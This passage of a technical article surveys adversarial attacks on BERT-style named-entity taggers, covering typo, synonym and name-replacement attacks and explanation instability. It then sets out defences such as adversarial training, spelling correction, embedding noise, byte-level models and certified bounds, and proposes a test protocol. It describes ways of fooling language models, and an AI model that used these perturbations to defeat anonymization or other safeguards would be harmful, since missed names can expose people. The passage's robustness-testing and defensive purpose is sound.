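The maximum covers altered texts $\tilde{s}$ for which the model predicts the same class. The distance between explanations is $(1 - r)/2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. In one example, changing "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key" lowered the classifier's confidence only from 0.99 to 0.95, but the correlation was −0.05, so the explanations were 0.525 apart and $k$ was 30. The attack worked against several kinds of explanation, including integrated gradients, and several models, including BERT.

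The correlation can be low even when the explanation is sound. In another of Ivankay and colleagues' examples, a sports story kept its class after "steelers" replaced "streak", but the correlation fell to 0.02. The Steelers are a football team, so a classifier could reasonably base the same answer on the new word. Determining whether the explanation or the model's use of the words has changed requires a test such as masking.

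Both studies searched for the worst case, and ordinary rewording seems to do less harm. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), paraphrasing lowered a stability score for BERT's SHAP explanations by 10% to 14%. The score was already low, between 0.11 and 0.18, and it cannot be compared with the success rates from 2022.

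*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) also measures the stability of explanations on only the texts that keep their predicted label after an edit, to separate unstable explanations from unstable predictions. It uses the Jaccard index to compare the five most influential tokens before and after each edit. If three of the five are the same, the index is 3/7, or 0.43.

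A developer can use the same idea to measure how much the scores vary when the model makes no error. For "The Republic of China bought flowers", the developer can replace "bought" with synonyms that leave every tag correct and record how much the scores of the other words change. If the score of "China" typically changes by 0.6, its change of 0.5 after "purchased" is not evidence about the cause of the error. The developer should compare the verb's change of 3.3 with its changes under the harmless synonyms, which may also be large.

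## Making a tagger harder to fool and checking that it worked

If typos break familiar names into pieces that the tagger handles badly, a developer can add correctly labelled sentences with such typos to the training data. This is called adversarial training, and it has the most evidence behind it of any defence for BERT taggers.

### Adversarial training step by step

1. Fine-tune a tagger on the original training data.
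2. Attack it on the same training sentences and keep the altered sentences that cause errors. The test sentences stay out of this step.
3. Give each altered sentence its correct labels. A misspelled name keeps its labels, an inserted word normally gets O, and a replacement name with more words than the old one needs extra I tags.
4. Train a new tagger on the original and altered sentences together.
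5. Attack the new tagger on the test set, starting the search again from the unaltered sentences.

Label shift does lasting harm in the third step. If an attack turns "Sydney" into "soccer" and the program copies the old label, the new tagger learns to label "soccer" as a place.

The fifth step is necessary because each tagger has its own weak points. Ideally, training would find the parameters $\theta$ that do best against the worst permitted version of every sentence, a goal that *Small Data, Big Noise* writes in this form:

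$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in N(x)} L(x', y; \theta) \Big]$$

Here $y$ is the set of correct labels, $L$ is the training loss and $N(x)$ contains the permitted versions of sentence $x$. The five steps only approximate this, because the attack finds versions that fool the tagger with its old parameters, and retraining changes which versions are worst. Testing the new tagger on the old adversarial sentences overstates its robustness. All of them fooled the old tagger, so even a tagger retrained on the original data with a different random seed would probably get some of them right.

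### More names found, but almost as many sentences fooled

Simoncini and Spanakis trained a BERT tagger on 5,000 sentences from CoNLL-2003, about a third of the training set, to imitate a project with little labelled text. They attacked it with DeepWordBug, allowing up to five character edits, including edits to names. They then retrained it with different numbers of adversarial examples and repeated the attack.

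| Examples added | Clean F1 | F1 under attack | Sentences fooled | Names mislabelled in fooled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 51% | 89% | 78% |
| 500 | 90% | 72% | 84% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 77% | 82% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 79% | 82% | 67% |

The first 500 examples raised F1 under attack by 21 points, but the share of sentences that fooled the tagger fell by only five points. The two changes can differ this much because a sentence counts as fooling the tagger if even one name in it is mislabelled. Suppose a test set has eight sentences with one name each and two sports results with ten names each.

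| | One-name sentences fooled | Names lost in each long sentence | Sentences fooled | Names still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 7 of 8 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 28 (32%) |
| After retraining | 7 of 8 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 19 of 28 (68%) |

Recall more than doubles, although the attack still succeeds on nine sentences out of ten. Something similar may have happened in the published results. Multiplying the last two columns of the first table gives the average share of names lost per sentence, which fell only from 69% to 60%. Recall, which gives every name equal weight, rose from 50% to 71%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from sentences with many names.

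Finding 21% more of the names is a large gain for a search engine but a smaller one for an anonymization system, where one missed name can identify someone. The five-point fall in the share of sentences that fooled the tagger could be due to chance, since the margin of error for a difference between two samples of 256 sentences is about six points at these rates.

The results for BERT-Attack, which replaces context words, look better, but the attack was weaker to begin with. With 500 examples, F1 under attack rose from 89% to 94% and the share of sentences fooled fell from 20% to 16%. With 1,000 examples, that share fell to 12%, and clean F1 rose from 90% to 91%. The 94% under attack is higher than the clean F1 only because the attacked sentences were ones that a tagger had originally labelled almost perfectly, while the clean F1 covers the whole test set.

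Simoncini and Spanakis recommend training on word-level examples, because misspelled ones are ungrammatical and unlikely to occur in practice. But they tested each retrained tagger only against the attack that had supplied its training examples, so their results don't show which kind gives better protection or whether training on synonyms helps against typos.

### Larger gains and an attack from outside the training data

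Jin and colleagues retrained taggers on examples in which their attack had changed up to three names or context words. F1 under attack rose by about 8% on CoNLL-2003 and 18% on OntoNotes. If these are percentage points, F1 went from 79% to about 87% and from 51% to about 69%. The abstract gives the same gains without mentioning the attack, but they can't be gains on unaltered text, because the OntoNotes tagger already had an F1 of 90.3% there and an 18% gain would push it above 100%.

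The larger gain on OntoNotes may come mainly from training on new names, which had caused most of the damage there. The attack drew replacement names from Wikidata for both training and testing, so some of the test names probably also appeared in the retraining data. Jin and colleagues also don't make clear whether they searched for new adversarial sentences after retraining.

A retraining experiment with CWBA, the white-box character attack, is more informative about unfamiliar attacks, although it did not include NER. Liu and colleagues tested a BERT slot-filling model on the ATIS flight enquiries and a news-topic classifier on AG News. They describe training new models on CWBA's examples, then attacking them with both CWBA and other methods.

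| Attack | ATIS F1, before and after retraining | AG News accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CWBA | 9.3, 58.5 | 3.2, 60.3 |
| DeepWordBug | 27.4, 44.8 | 23.7, 57.9 |
| Zéroe, look-alikes | 15.2, 56.3 | – |

The protection carried over to all the attacks, but their ranking by damage changed. On ATIS, CWBA did the most damage before retraining and DeepWordBug the least, but afterwards DeepWordBug did the most. A tester who repeated only CWBA would report an F1 of 58.5, even though DeepWordBug, an older and simpler attack, can lower the retrained model's F1 to 44.8. Both scores are far below the model's clean F1 of 96.7 before retraining, and Liu and colleagues report no clean score for the retrained model.

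### Correcting the spelling first

A spelling corrector can undo many typos before the tagger reads the text. Sperduti and Moreo note that many industrial systems work this way, but they argue that correction does not solve the problem, because words often have no single standard form ("labor" and "labour", for example) and correction can remove dialect features that matter for the task.

A spelling corrector can also easily treat a rare name as a typo. It might change the first name "Sylvain" to "sylvan", and the tagger would then miss a name it would otherwise have found. If an attacker deletes the "t" from "Boston", the corrector would leave "Boson" alone because "boson" is a word. Nor would it reverse an attack that replaces "bought" with "purchased", since neither word is misspelled.

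An anonymization system can reduce the damage by tagging both the original and the corrected text and removing every name found in either. An attacker then has to hide the name in both versions, but the system will also remove more ordinary words by mistake. The system must record how positions in the corrected text map to the original, or it may delete the wrong characters. Before using a corrector, a developer should run it on clean labelled text and count how many names it changes.

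### Replacing names in the training data

A tagger that has seen "Baghdad" many times can memorize its label and ignore the rest of the sentence. Replacing names at random during training makes memorization less useful. For example, "heads for Baghdad" might become "heads for Bari" in one pass through the data and "heads for New York" in the next, with the label sequence adjusted for the extra word. Unlike adversarial training, this method needs no attack or queries.

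Jin and colleagues' experiment is partial evidence that it works on taggers. Their training examples included replaced names, but they did not test the effect of replacing names separately from the effect of changing context words. Any such test should use names that never appear in the replacement list, because otherwise a higher score may mean only that the tagger has memorized more names.

### Noise in the embeddings

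Training can also alter the embeddings directly, without producing any new text. *Small Data, Big Noise* computes the gradient $g$ of the loss and moves each dimension of the embeddings by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$e_{\text{adv}} = e + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

The model then trains on $e_{\text{adv}}$ with the original labels. Random noise of the same size has much less effect on the loss. Suppose a token's embedding has 768 dimensions and the gradient has the same size $a$ in each. The adversarial step raises the loss by about $768\,a\epsilon$. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only $\sqrt{768}\,a\epsilon$, or about $28\,a\epsilon$. That change is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

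This advantage did not help against typos. The table shows the accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a newer variant of BERT, on the task of identifying how two words are related in meaning.

| Training | Clean | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 68.5% |
| Random noise | 89.1% | 61.2% | 57.2% | 69.4% |
| Adversarial noise | 89.8% | 60.8% | 57.2% | 68.7% |
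| Adversarial noise and character edits | 89.6% | 65.1% | 62.8% | 72.5% |

Noise alone raised the score by less than one point, probably because a typo that breaks a word moves its embedding much further than $\epsilon$. The last version also trained on real misspellings, using the gradient to estimate which of all possible single-character edits to a text would do the most harm. This raised the score by four to six points, but deleting a letter still lowered it by more than 24.

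The method may do even less for an ordinary BERT tagger. On a small set of banking questions, adversarial noise raised accuracy by an average of 19.6 points for models trained with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters. The gain was only 0.9 points when training updated the whole model, as Devlin and colleagues did for NER. None of these 2026 tests involved a tagger. Simoncini and Spanakis mention one earlier attempt on NER, *ASTRAL* (2020), which perturbed the embeddings of an older neural tagger during training and reduced overfitting.

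### Models that read characters or bytes

Another approach is to remove the subword vocabulary. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) splits text at spaces and passes the bytes of each word through a small encoder, which turns them into one vector. A larger model then processes the sequence of word vectors. Changing "boston" to "bosfon" replaces one of six bytes, whereas with BERT's tokenizer it would replace one familiar piece with three others.

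At up to 7 billion parameters, these models matched subword models on standard tasks and handled altered input significantly better. Neitemeier and colleagues built them to generate text, so the large model uses only the words to the left. A tagger also needs the words to the right, such as "said" in "Washington said", so it would need a two-way version. It would get exactly one vector per word and so wouldn't need a rule for combining subword tags. But a full stop would stay attached to the word before it, and an inserted space would still split "Boston" into "Bos" and "ton".

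The closest evidence for names comes from the PiMRef experiments, where CharacterBERT was much better than BERT at matching misspelled brand names. The task was to look up names without a surrounding sentence, so a character model may help most where a name appears with little context.

### Certified bounds

A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe, because a better search might succeed. Certified defences instead try to prove that no permitted change can alter the answer. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit how far an output $F$ can move when the embeddings change by $\delta$:

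$$|F(x+\delta) - F(x)| \le \sum_j M_j |\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{jk} |\delta_j| |\delta_k|$$

$M_j$ is an upper limit on the slope of $F$ in dimension $j$, and $T_{jk}$ is a limit on how quickly the slopes change. Training adds both to the loss, which pushes the model to make them smaller.

Suppose only one dimension changes, with $M = 2$ and $T = 4$ for every logit. A change of 0.5 can move a logit by at most $2 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.25 = 1.5$. If the correct label has a logit of 6 and the best wrong label has 2, the correct one stays at 4.5 or above and the wrong one at 3.5 or below, so the predicted label can't change. A change of 1 could move each logit by as much as 4. The correct label might then fall to 2 and the wrong one rise to 6, so the bound no longer guarantees a correct answer, though the model may still give one.

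Bouri and colleagues derived these limits for two older kinds of text classifier, a convolutional network and a recurrent one, but not for transformers or NER. Their method also assumes that the number of words stays the same, which rules out insertions and deletions. A typo that adds subwords would cause the same problem for a BERT tagger.

Their headline figures are weaker than the word "certified" implies, because they measure accuracy under three particular attacks. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, the convolutional network withstood one of the attacks on 88.6% of the texts it had classified correctly beforehand. Its accuracy on unaltered texts had fallen from 72.6% to 63.3%, so it would be right on about 56% of all texts under that attack (0.633 × 0.886).

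The best earlier method in the comparison scored 72.8% on clean text and 66.2% under the same attack. If the 66.2% covers all texts, the earlier method was better. The table does not show whether it does, but every earlier method scored lower under attack than on clean text, as one would expect if their figures covered all texts.

### An older tagger against a transformer

Walkowiak compared two Polish taggers, Liner2 and WiNER. Liner2 is a CRF that uses hand-designed features such as spelling patterns and dictionary information, while WiNER is a transformer built on Polish RoBERTa. He replaced one name at a time with another of the same type, using up to five replacements for each. KPWr is a collection of mixed Polish texts, and CEN contains texts about economics.

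| | KPWr, original | KPWr, names replaced | CEN, original | CEN, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, CRF | 86% | 76% | 88% | 76% |
| F1, transformer | 89% | 71% | 92% | 75% |
| Names missed, CRF | 33.6% | 22.2% | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Names missed, transformer | 5.1% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Names partly missed, CRF | 6.2% | 17.0% | 6.1% | 19.5% |
| Names partly missed, transformer | 8.4% | 22.2% | 4.5% | 20.3% |

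Walkowiak concludes that the CRF tagger is more robust. It lost less F1 on both datasets and finished five points ahead of the transformer on KPWr and one point ahead on CEN. For anonymization, though, the transformer did better. After the names were replaced, it completely missed 8.7% of them on KPWr, while the CRF tagger missed 22.2%. Including partly missed names, the figures are 31% for the transformer and 39% for the CRF tagger. F1 and the share of missed names can rank the taggers differently because Walkowiak's F1 also counts the labels of ordinary words.

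Some of the figures are hard to interpret. The CRF tagger seems to miss fewer names on KPWr after the attack than before, possibly because the figures after the attack average over several versions of each text, which changes how much each text counts. Polish names also change their endings with grammatical case, and Walkowiak does not describe adjusting them, so some replacements were probably ungrammatical.

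The comparison can't show that a CRF layer itself makes a tagger robust, because the two systems differ in almost everything else. *RockNER* found the opposite in English, where replacing names hurt a recurrent tagger more than a BERT tagger, although both had a CRF layer. When Walkowiak changed the context instead of the names, the transformer still scored higher on both datasets.

### Newer encoders and large language models

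Attack results for newer models used as taggers are hard to find. The 2026 experiments with DeBERTa-v3 concern other tasks. Jin and colleagues attacked a large language model used as a tagger, but it was LLaMA 2, from 2023. One-word changes to CoNLL-2003 sentences fooled LLaMA 2 less often than they fooled the BERT tagger. This does not show that LLaMA 2 is more robust, because the attack modified 19.7% of tokens for LLaMA 2 and 11% for BERT, which suggests that the test sentences or the counting method differed. Adversarial training raised LLaMA 2's F1 under attack by 3.1%.

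Gemini did better on new names in *Padārtha*, the Sanskrit benchmark, but that test used ordinary text and did not search for changes that cause errors. Anyone planning to replace a BERT tagger with a current language model should therefore attack both on the same sentences. If the language model's answers vary between runs, the tester should repeat each query. Otherwise, an attack may seem to succeed when the answer would have changed anyway.

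### A test protocol

The tester should choose the test attacks before training and keep at least one attack of each kind out of the training data. A tagger trained on DeepWordBug's typos could be tested on Charmer and on a synonym attack on the context. Replacement names for the test should come from a separate list.

To check whether the search for adversarial examples was worth the effort, the developer can train a control tagger on the same number of extra sentences, with random edits of the same kind. If it does as well as the adversarially trained tagger, the developer can use random edits, which take much less computation to produce.

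The attacker in the test should know the defence. If the system includes a spelling corrector, the search should run on the corrector and tagger together and look for typos that the corrector leaves alone or turns into the wrong word. A defence that makes gradients small may keep gradient-based attacks from finding errors that still exist, so the tester should also run a black-box search. Success rates at several query limits, such as 100, 500 and 2,000, show whether the defence prevents errors or only makes them slower to find. To check the attack itself, the tester can remove the limits on edits. If the attack still rarely succeeds, it probably has a fault.

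The comparison should use only names that both taggers found in the original text. If each tagger is tested on the names it found itself, one that finds only easy names can look robust. The report should also give clean F1 and clean recall on names absent from the training data, since a defence may protect familiar names but make the tagger miss more rare ones.

Finally, the tester should train each version with several random seeds, because a difference between two single runs may be due to chance. Suppose three ordinary taggers have F1 scores under attack of 47, 51 and 55, and three defended ones have 52, 58 and 61. The averages are 51 and 57, but the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the six-point gain is promising but not convincing. The tester should train more taggers before relying on the defence.
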